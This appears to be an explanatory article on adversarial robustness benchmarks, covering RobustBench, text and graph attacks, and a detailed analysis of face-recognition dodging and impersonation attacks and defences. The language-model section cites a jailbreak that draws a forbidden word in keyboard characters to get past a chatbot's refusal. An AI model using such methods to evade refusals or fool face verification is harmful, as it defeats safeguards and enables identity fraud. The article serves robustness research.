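# Adversarial robustness benchmarks for face recognition, language models and graph learning

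## What does an adversarial robustness benchmark measure?

An adversarial robustness benchmark is a standard test of how well a machine learning model performs when someone alters its input to make it fail. An ordinary benchmark scores a model on unaltered data. Designers of a robustness benchmark fix the test inputs, limit how far an attacker may change them, and count the answers that stay correct. The best-known robustness benchmarks test image classifiers, and those for face recognition, language models and graph data take much of their vocabulary from these.

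The weakness is older than deep learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists work from 2004 that found it in linear classifiers used in spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to find damaging changes to a neural network's input by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the input raise the model's error fastest.

Random testing would mostly miss rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker searches for failures deliberately, so attacks can help estimate worst-case performance, while ordinary test data give an average.

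### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, even though the right answer has not changed. For example, someone shifts the colours of a horse photograph too slightly for people to notice, and an animal classifier labels it a deer. If the edit had turned the picture into one of a deer, the label would be correct and the picture would not be an adversarial example.

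A *threat model* is a stated set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and may change. For the horse photograph, the assumptions might be that the attacker wants any wrong label, has no copy of the classifier, and may alter the pixels a little. Changing the attacker's goal changes the test. An attacker who needs the label "deer" has a harder job than one who will accept any wrong label. In malware detection, as Carlini and colleagues point out, defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. Success rates under different threat models are therefore not comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes this point about targeted attacks and attacks that merely degrade performance.

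The *perturbation budget* is the largest change the attacker may make. Each pixel in a digital photograph has three colour values from 0 to 255, and the most common budget for small images lets the attacker change every value by up to 8. Researchers write this as an ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") limit of 8/255. An ℓ2 limit instead caps the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere. An ℓ0 limit caps the number of pixels changed, but not how much each one changes. A model that withstands a faint change across the whole picture may still fail when an attacker turns twenty pixels bright red.

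Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows everything about the model. With the animal classifier's file on their own computer, for example, they can calculate which way to change each pixel. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker has no access to the internals and can at most submit photographs to a website and read the labels it returns. Even so, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries, according to NIST. NIST uses *gray-box attack* for the whole range of partial knowledge between these two. In a narrower use of the term, the attacker has only the training data, such as the photographs the website's owner used to train the classifier.

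An attacker without access can still run a white-box attack on a *surrogate model*, a model they can inspect, such as an animal classifier they trained themselves on similar photographs. The attacker alters the horse photograph until the surrogate labels it a deer, then uploads the result to the real website. This *transfer attack* often works because different models tend to learn similar boundaries between classes.

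Suppose the website's owner blurs every photograph before classifying it. An attack prepared without the blur may fail, because blurring smooths out fine changes. An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence. In this case, the attacker includes the blur in the calculation and searches for changes that still work after blurring. Carlini and colleagues regard a test without adaptive attacks as "of very limited utility", and adaptive attacks have overturned many published scores.

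Most robustness research on images assumes the white-box case, even though real attackers seldom know so much about the model. The usual reason, given in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), is that full access permits the strongest attacks, which measure robustness most accurately. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less, but the converse does not hold.

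### Robust accuracy and why attacks overstate it

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets right. *Robust accuracy* is the share for which no permitted change produces an error. For a model *f* and *n* test inputs,

$$
\text{robust accuracy}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x') = y_i \ \text{ for every } x' \in S(x_i)\,\big]
$$

Here $x_i$ is a test input, $y_i$ its correct answer, and $S(x_i)$ the set of all versions of the input that the budget permits, including the unaltered one. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. One permitted version that the model gets wrong is enough to turn a 1 into a 0, so robust accuracy can be far below clean accuracy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, examined an ordinary image classifier with a clean accuracy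 of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

Nobody can compute the formula directly for a model of useful size. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 colour values. If each can move up or down by as many as 8 whole steps, it can take up to 17 values, which gives the image up to roughly 10 to the power of 3,780 permitted versions. Cleverer methods than checking every version do not remove the difficulty. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

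In practice, researchers run an attack and count how many correct predictions it turns into errors. Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and an attack finds a permitted change that causes an error on 300 of those 940. Robust accuracy is then *at most* 64%, because 640 correct predictions remain. Anyone can confirm the 300 failures by checking the altered photographs, but some of the other 640 may still be vulnerable because the attack tried only some of the permitted changes. A better search might break 40 more and lower the figure to 60%, and no further attack can raise it. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a stronger attack gives a tighter bound.

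The same numbers give an *attack success rate* of about 32% (300 of 940), which is the share of attempted attacks that make the model give the wrong answer. Papers differ in what they count as a success. Carlini and colleagues mention that some researchers count any altered input whose label differs from the model's original label, even if that original label was wrong.

Running two strong attacks on the same models shows how loose the bound can be. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a new attack, GRS, with an existing one, sAA, under a budget that counts changed pixels. Across 13 set-ups on small images, GRS broke 455 cases that sAA missed, and sAA broke 263 that GRS missed, so a robustness score from either attack alone would have been too high.

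An attack may also fail for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness. The most popular white-box method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly takes a step along the gradient and trims the result back to the budget. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published classifier whose internal scores were so large that the computer rounded the gradient to zero for almost every pixel value. The classifier looked robust because PGD had no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by one constant does not change the classifier's decisions, but it let PGD make progress and produced a much more accurate estimate of robustness.

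A *certificate* is a proof that no permitted change can alter the model's answer on a given input, so the share of inputs with a certificate is a lower bound on the model's true robustness. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of their scores because the bounds often fall far below the true robustness, especially for models not trained for certification.

### The standard test for image classifiers

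RobustBench, the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues set up in 2020, is the usual benchmark for images. It fixes the data, the perturbation budget and the attack. The datasets are CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes, such as horse, ship and truck), CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and ImageNet (larger pictures in a thousand classes). Each colour value may change by up to 8/255 on the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet, and a separate track uses an ℓ2 budget. The attack is AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's set of four attacks, which needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and one is a black-box attack that uses no gradients. They run in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

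AutoAttack became established because it showed that many published robust accuracies were too high. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and measured a lower robust accuracy than the published one in all but two cases. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed it as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

When a benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, a defence can score well by defeating only those attacks. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude three kinds of classifier: those with zero gradients, those that behave randomly, and those that run an optimization for every input. In their experience, such designs mostly make standard attacks fail without making the model much more robust. They acknowledge that this restriction makes the benchmark more reliable but limits the defences it covers. The leaderboard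 also lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy measured under any attack, and outsiders can submit adaptive attacks through the RobustBench website.

AutoAttack is still the leaderboard's standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) confirms. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the 186 robust models on the leaderboard with "vanilla" models, which are trained without any defence. The top entry on every track is a 2024 model from the same research group.

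| Track | Models listed | Leader, clean accuracy | Leader, robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

In the version of the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues published, the best CIFAR-10 model, from March 2021, scored 66.56%. The top score rose by a little under nine points over the next three years. No entry is newer than 2024, so the table may understate what a model trained in 2026 can do.

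The listed models are robust mainly because they were trained on adversarial examples, a method called *adversarial training*. This method lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Bunzel puts the average loss at 7.92 percentage points for the 41 models on the main CIFAR-10 track whose exact architecture also has a published ordinary version.

All of this depends on changes within the budget not altering the correct answer, which is only roughly true even for images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the CIFAR-10 images that their best model had misclassified after AutoAttack altered them. They estimate that about 10% of AutoAttack's images no longer fit their original label. One image labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to the people who saw it. The study was small, but if the estimate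 is about right, people couldn't get a perfect score on this test either.

The pixel budget also doesn't describe many real attackers, who can put a sticker on a road sign. Carlini and colleagues defend it on the narrower grounds that a model that fails under this simple budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, although success under the budget doesn't guarantee success under those conditions.

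### Faces: a comparison in place of a label

A face recognition model turns each photograph into a *face embedding*, a list of numbers. Training moves embeddings of the same person close together and those of different people apart. The model does not usually pick from a fixed list of classes, because it has to handle people who were not in its training data. To verify an identity, say at a passport gate, the system compares the embedding of the live photograph with that of the stored one and accepts them as the same person if the two are similar enough.

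A face verification system accepts two images as the same person if their similarity reaches a chosen threshold. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) used a threshold of 0.448, the point at which the system wrongly accepts strangers at the same rate as it wrongly rejects the right person. An attack that raises the similarity between two strangers to 0.50 succeeds at that threshold but would fail at 0.55, even with the same model and altered image. A robustness score for face verification therefore applies to a model at a particular threshold.

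Face recognition also has two kinds of wrong answer. An attacker can alter a face image so that it no longer matches its owner (*dodging*), for instance to escape surveillance, or so that it matches someone else (*impersonation*), for instance to unlock that person's account. *RobFR* (2020), a robustness benchmark for face recognition, treats the two separately and describes impersonation as generally harder. A stricter threshold for declaring a match makes impersonation harder still and dodging easier, so a single robust accuracy for both would hide a trade-off that the system's operator has to make.

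### Text: a small edit can change the right answer

Much of the robustness testing of language models builds on GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine English-language tasks from 2018 with short texts and fixed answers. In one task, the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In another, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and in several others, whether one sentence follows from another.

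An attacker can change a colour value in an image by one step out of 255, but can only replace a word or leave it. The gradient that guides an attack on an image also does not point to any particular word in the dictionary. The attack budget is a worse problem, because a limit on the number of words replaced does not account for changes in meaning. If "dull" is replaced with "boring" in the review "The plot is never dull", the review is still positive, so a model that now labels it negative has made a mistake. If "never" is replaced with "always", the review becomes negative, so the same label would be correct. Both edits replace one word, so a benchmark that relied on this limit would treat them alike and count some right answers as failures.

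Large edits, however, may leave the meaning unchanged. NIST cites an attack on chatbots in which a forbidden word is drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters. The text looks entirely different but the request is the same, and a chatbot that refuses the request when the word is written plainly answers it when the word is drawn. No simple distance measures changes in meaning, so people have to read the altered sentences. *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), which applies 14 attacks to GLUE tasks, uses crowd workers to check that the altered examples are still valid.

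### Graphs: inputs that depend on one another

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. In a citation graph, each node is a scientific paper, described by the words in it, and each edge is a citation. A *graph neural network* predicts something about the nodes, such as a paper's subject, using information from each node and its neighbours. In a simple version, each layer averages the descriptions of a node's neighbours and combines the result with the node's own. After two layers, the prediction for a node depends on everything within two steps of it.

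If an attacker adds one false citation between two papers that have ten neighbours each and none in common, the model's internal descriptions of those two papers change in the first layer. The second layer passes the change on to their neighbours, so the predictions for 22 papers may differ. In an image test, altering one photograph does not affect the prediction for another, so the formula for robust accuracy can use a separate attack for each input.

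For a graph the tester has to decide whether to do the same. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) distinguishes an attacker who wants one particular error from an attacker who wants to lower a classifier's overall performance. The first kind calls for a fresh attack on each node, with all other changes undone in between. The second calls for one altered graph *G′* that does as much damage as possible to all nodes together:

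$$
\min_{G' \in S(G)} \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(G')_v = y_v \,\big]
$$

Here $S(G)$ is the set of permitted versions of the whole graph *G*, and $f(G')_v$ is the model's answer for node *v*. With the same set of permitted graphs, the true worst-case score under this shared attack is never lower than the score under a separate attack on each node, because the attacker must use a single graph against every node. A model can therefore look more robust simply because the tester chose the shared attack.

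The graph may also be the training data. Often the same citation graph contains both the papers with known subjects, from which the model learns, and the papers whose subjects it has to predict. *Evasion* means altering the data on which a trained model runs, and *poisoning* means altering the data from which it learns. The two are easy to tell apart for a photograph, but adding a false citation to a shared graph can be either. It is evasion if the tester keeps the trained model as it was, and poisoning if the tester retrains it on the altered graph. With retraining, the false citation can change the model's parameters and therefore its predictions for papers many steps away.

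## How much must a face image change to fool a recognition model?

RobFR was the first large robustness benchmark for face recognition. Xiao Yang, Dingcheng Yang and colleagues introduced it in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition* (2020, revised 2021). They attacked 15 ordinary models, nine models with a defence and two commercial services.

The ordinary models differ in their backbone and their loss function. The *backbone* is the network that turns a photograph into an embedding. RobFR covers large backbones such as ResNet50 and light ones such as MobileNet and ShuffleNet, which were designed for phones. The *loss function* is the quantity that training minimises, and it determines how hard training pushes the embeddings of different people apart. SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace are loss functions that require a clear margin between those embeddings. The same names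 also refer to published models trained with these losses.

The benchmark uses four datasets. LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild) contains everyday photographs of well-known people, and YTF (YouTube Faces) contains video frames. CFP-FP pairs frontal photographs with profiles. MegaFace tests identification, where the system searches a very large gallery for one person. The white-box figures below are for LFW.

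### When two photographs count as a match

RobFR compares two photographs by the squared distance between their embeddings. For a model *f* with threshold δ,

$$
D_f(x_1,x_2)=\lVert f(x_1)-f(x_2)\rVert_2^2, \qquad \text{same person if } D_f(x_1,x_2)<\delta
$$

If the model scales every embedding to length 1, this distance equals 2 − 2*s*, where *s* is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. Requiring a similarity above some threshold is then equivalent to requiring a distance below a corresponding threshold.

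Yang and colleagues set each model's threshold on unaltered LFW pairs before attacking it. The models need separate thresholds because their embeddings spread out differently. A distance of 1.4 may be typical of two photographs of the same person in one model and of two strangers in another. With a single threshold, some models would accept nearly everyone and seem vulnerable to impersonation only because the threshold was too loose for them.

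Each attack starts from a photograph *x*, which the attacker alters, and a reference photograph *xʳ*, which stays as it is. For dodging, both show the same person, and the attacker pushes them apart within the budget ε:

$$
\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le\varepsilon} D_f(x',x^r)
$$

For impersonation, they show different people, and the attacker pulls them together:

$$
\min_{\lVert x'-x\rVert_p\le\varepsilon} D_f(x',x^r)
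$$

Dodging succeeds when the distance reaches δ, and impersonation succeeds when it drops below δ.

RobFR uses four white-box attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step along the gradient, and the basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small ones. The momentum iterative method (MIM) also keeps a running total of earlier gradients, which helps it past places where the latest gradient would lead it astray. Li and Shao (2025), in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, write one step of MIM for dodging as

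$$
g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla D_f(x'_t,x^r)}{\lVert\nabla D_f(x'_t,x^r)\rVert_1},\qquad x'_{t+1}=x'_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})
$$

where μ sets how much of the old gradients to keep and α is the step size. The fourth attack, C&W (named after Carlini and Wagner), has no fixed budget. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that lasts until the model's decision flips. It is the strongest of the four under the ℓ2 measure.

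The benchmark reports three measures. One is the attack success rate at a fixed budget. Another is the median smallest perturbation: for each pair, the tester records the smallest change that flipped the decision, then takes the middle value over all pairs. The last is a curve of success rate against budget. If $\varepsilon_i^*$ is the smallest successful change for pair *i* out of *N* pairs, the curve is

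$$
\text{success rate}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\varepsilon_i^*\le\varepsilon]
$$

and the median is the budget at which it reaches 50%. The curve matters because two models with the same median can behave very differently at other budgets. One may fail on almost every pair at about the same budget, while the other fails on some pairs almost immediately and holds out on others for a long time. Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, recommended such curves after finding that the relative robustness of two models can change with the attack configuration.

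Like robust accuracy measured with an attack, this median is an upper bound that a better attack could lower.

### Ordinary models fail at about one colour level

All figures are in colour levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Yang and colleagues divide the usual ℓ2 length of the change by the square root of the number of colour values, which gives the root-mean-square change per value.

ArcFace classifies 99.5% of unaltered LFW pairs correctly. Under the C&W attack, the median smallest perturbation that fools it is 0.79 for dodging and 0.64 for impersonation. An average change of less than one level per colour value, too small to see, is therefore enough for half the pairs.

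Dividing by the square root affects comparisons with other benchmarks. For a face image of 112 by 112 pixels, ArcFace's 0.79 corresponds to an undivided ℓ2 length of about 0.60, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. This is more than the 0.5 that RobustBench allows on CIFAR-10, but CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, so RobustBench's limit allows an average change of about 2.3 levels per value, nearly three times ArcFace's 0.79.

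The project's code repository, ShawnXYang's *Face Robustness Benchmark (RobFR)*, lists results for 11 of the ordinary models. Each pair of figures in the table below gives dodging first, then impersonation. BIM is the strongest ℓ∞ attack on all 11.

| Model | Clean accuracy | C&W, ℓ2 | BIM, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.2% | 0.54 / 0.61 | 1.17 / 1.31 |
| SphereFace | 98.2% | 0.56 / 0.50 | 1.06 / 0.92 |
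| CosFace | 98.7% | 0.65 / 0.54 | 1.30 / 1.00 |
| ArcFace | 99.5% | 0.79 / 0.64 | 1.53 / 1.20 |
| MobileFace | 99.5% | 0.71 / 0.49 | 1.44 / 0.94 |
| MobileNet | 99.4% | 0.62 / 0.44 | 1.22 / 0.83 |
| MobileNetV2 | 99.3% | 0.59 / 0.48 | 1.17 / 0.91 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.5% | 0.62 / 0.39 | 1.28 / 0.77 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 99.2% | 0.61 / 0.43 | 1.23 / 0.84 |
| ResNet50 | 99.7% | 0.79 / 0.55 | 1.59 / 1.05 |
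| IR | 99.6% | 0.78 / 0.71 | 1.66 / 1.41 |

Some of the ℓ∞ figures are below 1, a change that an ordinary image file can't store because its colour values are whole numbers. The white-box code saves the altered images as unrounded arrays, so these figures apply to an attacker who can feed numbers straight into the model. An attacker who has to submit a file must change at least one colour value by at least one level. The difference is small in practice, but comparisons between figures such as 0.77 and 0.94 have little bearing on an attack with real files.

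Clean accuracy is a poor guide to robustness here. ShuffleNetV1 and ArcFace are both 99.5% accurate on clean images, but an impersonator needs to change an image by only 0.39 levels to fool ShuffleNetV1, compared with 0.64 for ArcFace. The heavier backbones, ResNet50 and IR (a ResNet variant), withstand somewhat larger changes than any of the five MobileNet-type and ShuffleNet-type networks, in both dodging and impersonation attacks.

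Face images altered to fool one recognition model can also fool others, but the success rate varies by model. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) generated impersonation attacks on ArcFace and tested them on nine other models. The attacks made with MIM fooled MobileFace 65.8% of the time and ShuffleNetV2 56.7%, but FaceNet only 29.3% and ResNet-101 25.8%.

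The effect of the loss function is less clear. The four published models at the top of the table differ in backbone as well as loss, so ArcFace's lead over SphereFace may come from either. The 2023 transfer results include a cleaner comparison of three losses on the same 50-layer IR backbone. Attacks prepared on ArcFace succeeded 51.9% of the time against models trained with ordinary softmax loss, 52.7% with SphereFace loss and 69.7% with CosFace loss. This doesn't show that CosFace loss makes a model weak, because CosFace and ArcFace are closely related losses and an attack may carry over better to a model that resembles the one it was prepared on. *FACESEC*, another evaluation framework for face recognition, also found that ArcFace tends to be more robust than the other models it tested.

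The ranking also depends on the attacker's goal. FaceNet is the easiest of the 11 models to dodge under C&W but the third hardest to impersonate someone on. A comparatively strict threshold would produce this combination, so FaceNet's position may reflect its threshold as much as the network itself. All these differences are modest, since for either goal the best ordinary model in the table withstands less than twice the ℓ2 change that the worst does.

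### Defences that look strong against weak attacks

The repository lists five of the defended models. Three of the defences process the photograph before the model receives it. JPEG compression removes fine detail, bit reduction rounds the colours to fewer levels, and random resizing and padding changes the image's size and position each time. The other two defences use adversarial training. PGD-AT trains on images that PGD has altered, and TRADES adds a penalty when the model's outputs for a clean image and its altered version differ.

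The undefended IR model appears to be the base for these defences, so it serves as the comparison. Figures again give dodging first.

| Model | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ℓ2 | BIM, ℓ2 | C&W, ℓ2 | BIM, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR, undefended | 99.6% | 1.30 / 1.05 | 0.84 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.71 | 1.66 / 1.41 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.46 / 2.00 | 1.36 / 1.16 | 0.75 / 0.67 | 2.77 / 2.23 |
| Bit reduction | 99.6% | 1.37 / 1.06 | 0.86 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.74 | 2.00 / 1.12 |
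| Random resizing | 99.4% | 4.50 / 8.01 | 2.05 / 2.20 | 1.86 / 2.02 | 4.56 / 4.77 |
| PGD-AT | 91.3% | 4.14 / 3.95 | 2.37 / 2.37 | 2.06 / 2.14 | 10.34 / 10.23 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 4.37 / 4.41 | 2.70 / 2.73 | 2.38 / 2.51 | 10.59 / 10.30 |

Under FGSM, JPEG compression nearly doubles the change an attacker needs for dodging, from 1.30 to 2.46 levels. The gain shrinks to about 60% under BIM. Under C&W there is no gain, and the compressed model fails at 0.75, slightly below the undefended model's 0.78. Testing only with FGSM would therefore overstate the protection. Compression seems to hinder the weaker attacks without removing the small changes that fool the model.

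Under FGSM, random resizing beats both adversarially trained models, with an impersonation figure of 8.01 against 3.95 and 4.41. Under C&W, its figure drops to 2.02, which is lower than both of theirs but still almost three times the undefended model's. If the C&W figure is right, random resizing provides most of PGD-AT's ℓ2 benefit and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

The figure of 2.02 is probably too high unless the C&W attack averaged the gradient over many random resizings before each step, as an adaptive attacker would. The gradient for one random resizing is partly wrong for the next, so an attack that follows single gradients is much less efficient. RobustBench excludes classifiers with random behaviour for the same reason.

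Adversarial training raises the median ℓ∞ change that BIM needs to just over 10 levels, compared with 1 to 2 for most ordinary models. At RobustBench's budget of 8 levels for small images, BIM would therefore fail on more than half the pairs. The gain is smaller under ℓ2, where C&W needs about three times the change it needs against the undefended model.

The ℓ∞ figure of about 10 is less well supported than the ℓ2 figures, because the ℓ∞ results include FGSM, BIM and MIM but no equivalent of C&W, and none come from AutoAttack. Under ℓ2, C&W gives figures 8% to 13% lower than BIM for the two adversarially trained models. A stronger ℓ∞ attack might lower the 10 by a similar amount or more, but the gap to the undefended models would still be large.

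The loss of accuracy is severe for face recognition. The standard LFW test has 3,000 pairs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people, so a model with 99.6% accuracy makes about 24 wrong decisions, and one with 91.3% makes about 520. An operator who cares about ordinary errors at a passport gate would be unlikely to accept that increase. The loss is close to the average of about 8 points that Bunzel measured for image classifiers, but ordinary models have almost solved the LFW task.

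### Is impersonation really harder than dodging?

Yang and colleagues' white-box results suggest that impersonation is easier than dodging, although they conclude the opposite. Under C&W with the ℓ2 measure, impersonation takes a smaller change than dodging for 14 of the 15 ordinary models, all except FaceNet.

In face verification, dodging starts from two photographs of one person and impersonation from photographs of two people, so success at one doesn't imply success at the other. The idea that impersonation must be harder probably comes from image classification, where an attack that forces a chosen wrong label also counts as forcing any wrong label, so forcing the chosen label can never be easier.

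Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, altered photographs of an attacker to match a victim, then checked whether the models still recognised the attacker. With MobileFace as the surrogate and a budget of 10 levels, one standard attack matched the victim in an average of 25.6% of cases on the black-box models. The same images hid the attacker's identity in 18.2% of cases on FaceNet and only 2.2% on IR152, a larger ResNet-type model, compared with 99.2% on MobileFace itself. Many of the images that matched the victim on the other models therefore also matched the attacker. This can happen because the model checks each pair separately, and one embedding can lie within the threshold distance of two people.

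Which goal needs the smaller change depends on the threshold. The repository's sample log includes four successful dodging attacks on MobileFace, which end at similarity scores between 0.209 and 0.211. Since the attack searches for the smallest change that works, MobileFace's threshold is probably just above 0.21. That is lenient compared with the usual limit for many systems, which Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, put at an angle of 70 degrees between embeddings, a cosine similarity of about 0.34.

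Suppose two photographs of one person typically have a cosine similarity of 0.65, and photographs of two strangers have a similarity of 0. The squared distances are then 0.70 and 2.00. A similarity threshold of 0.21 corresponds to a squared distance of 1.58, so the dodger has to raise the distance by 0.88, while the impersonator has to lower it by only 0.42. With a threshold of 0.34, the required changes are nearly equal, at 0.62 and 0.68. This calculation is rough, because equal movements of the embedding needn't require equal changes to the pixels, but it shows how a lenient threshold could produce the white-box pattern.

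Dodging is usually easier than impersonation in black-box tests, as Yang and colleagues concluded. They report that 76.7% of dodging attacks and 65.0% of impersonation attacks succeeded against Microsoft's commercial service. *Boosting the Adversarial Transferability of Surrogate Models with Dark Knowledge* (2022), which shares two authors with RobFR, gives figures for four of the published models. Its attacks used a 50-layer IR surrogate, an ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels, and 3,000 LFW pairs for each goal.

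| Target model | Dodging success | Impersonation success |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 79.2% | 45.4% |
| SphereFace | 95.6% | 84.5% |
| CosFace | 93.2% | 76.3% |
| ArcFace | 77.4% | 60.6% |

Li and Shao also found that dodging with MIM succeeded more often than impersonation in all 12 pairings of these four models as surrogate and target. The average success rates were 70% for dodging and 48% for impersonation.

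These results explain why Yang and colleagues drew their conclusion, but they don't establish it for the white-box case. A white-box median measures how far away the threshold is when the attacker knows the best direction. A transfer attack with a budget of 8 levels can change the image several times as much as an ordinary model would withstand, so distance is rarely the obstacle. Its success depends on whether a direction that works on the surrogate also works on the target. A dodger can move the embedding almost anywhere far from the original person, but an impersonator has to move it towards one particular person, and the pixels that do that may differ between the two models.

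If this explanation is right, the black-box advantage for dodging should shrink on models where impersonation needs a much smaller change than dodging, and it does. Li and Shao also tested four other backbones, all trained with the same loss, and dodging was easier in only 9 of 12 pairings. The target was ShuffleNetV1 in two of the three exceptions and MobileFace in the third. In the repository's C&W results, these are the two models where the change needed for impersonation is smallest relative to the change needed for dodging. FaceNet, the only model in those results where impersonation needs the larger change, shows the widest gap in favour of dodging as a target in both studies.

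The size of the budget matters in the same way. When Li and Shao reduced it, impersonation became the easier goal on two of three targets. The distance to the threshold matters again when the attack can change the image less.

For most of these models, impersonation is harder than dodging when the attacker has a generous budget but no access to the target model. With full access, impersonation usually takes a smaller change than dodging. Some later tests are nevertheless designed on the assumption that impersonation is harder in general. *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input* (2022) gave impersonation a budget of 16 levels and dodging 8. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) allowed 50,000 queries for impersonation and 10,000 for dodging. Because the limits differ, success rates in such tests can't show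 which goal is harder.

### Stronger attacks and newer models

RobFR's black-box scores are out of date because they depend on how well attacks transferred in 2020 and 2021, and attacks have improved since. Yang and colleagues designed their own transfer attack, LGC, which covers random facial landmarks at every step so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one feature. In Li and Shao's 2025 rerun, LGC beat plain MIM by less than two points on average.

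Li and Shao attribute the difficulty to models relying on different features, which they found by mapping the parts of a face that most affected the similarity score. An attack that destroys the features one model uses may leave another model's features intact. Their attack, AAA, first runs MIM on the surrogate and records at each step which internal features matter most. As the image changes, the surrogate comes to rely on other parts of the face. AAA then adds up these records and attacks all the features together, weighting each by its total.

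The averages below cover the 12 pairings of FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace. "DI" means the attack also applies random transformations to the image at every step.

| Attack | Average dodging success | Average impersonation success |
|---|---|---|
| MIM | 70.2% | 48.3% |
| LGC | 71.9% | 49.6% |
| LGC with DI | 76.0% | 53.6% |
| AAA with DI | 81.3% | 57.7% |

The models are the same in every row, so the rise of about 10 points from top to bottom comes entirely from better attacks. Dodging success rose most for the hardest pairing, from 45.4% to 67.7% with FaceNet as the surrogate and ArcFace as the target.

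The table also shows that the choice of test models has changed slowly. Li and Shao's 2025 experiments still centre on models that RobFR covered in 2020. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues also tested models trained with newer methods such as MagFace and CurricularFace. Their improved attack hid the attacker's identity more often on several of these models too, but they didn't measure the smallest change needed to fool each model, so their results can't extend RobFR's white-box ranking.

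In a more recent test, Kim and colleagues generated new faces that a human would see as a different person from the target but the model matches to the target. The attack sets no limit on how much the pixels can change, and adversarial training against small pixel changes gives no obvious protection from it. Most of RobFR's adversarially trained models still resisted the attack, but one did not. *FACESEC* found a clearer weakness, since adversarial face masks often fooled even adversarially trained models.

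The evidence for face models built on transformers is indirect. A transformer divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another, whereas a convolutional network such as ResNet builds its description from small neighbourhoods of pixels. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of how transformers fail, warns that early claims that transformers are more robust often relied on comparing large, heavily pre-trained transformers with smaller convolutional networks.

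According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), that advantage disappeared in a 2021 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who matched the two kinds of network in size and gave them the same training. The networks then no longer differed in robustness to PGD, AutoAttack and patch attacks. The experiment used general image classifiers, whereas face models train with different losses for a different task. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that replacing a ResNet with a transformer would by itself move a face model from about one level to ten.

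Using a transformer and a convolutional network together may protect better against transfer attacks than using either alone. *In Transformer We Trust?* reports that combining a transformer with a large ResNet significantly improved black-box robustness in image classification, because a single change to an image seldom fools both. An attacker with full access to both networks could still search for a change that fools them both.

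## Can altered face images be detected or tolerated?

A face recognition system can respond to altered images in two ways. It can run a *detector* first and reject any image that looks altered. It can also try to recognise the person anyway, using either a recognition model that withstands the changes or a *purifier* that removes them.

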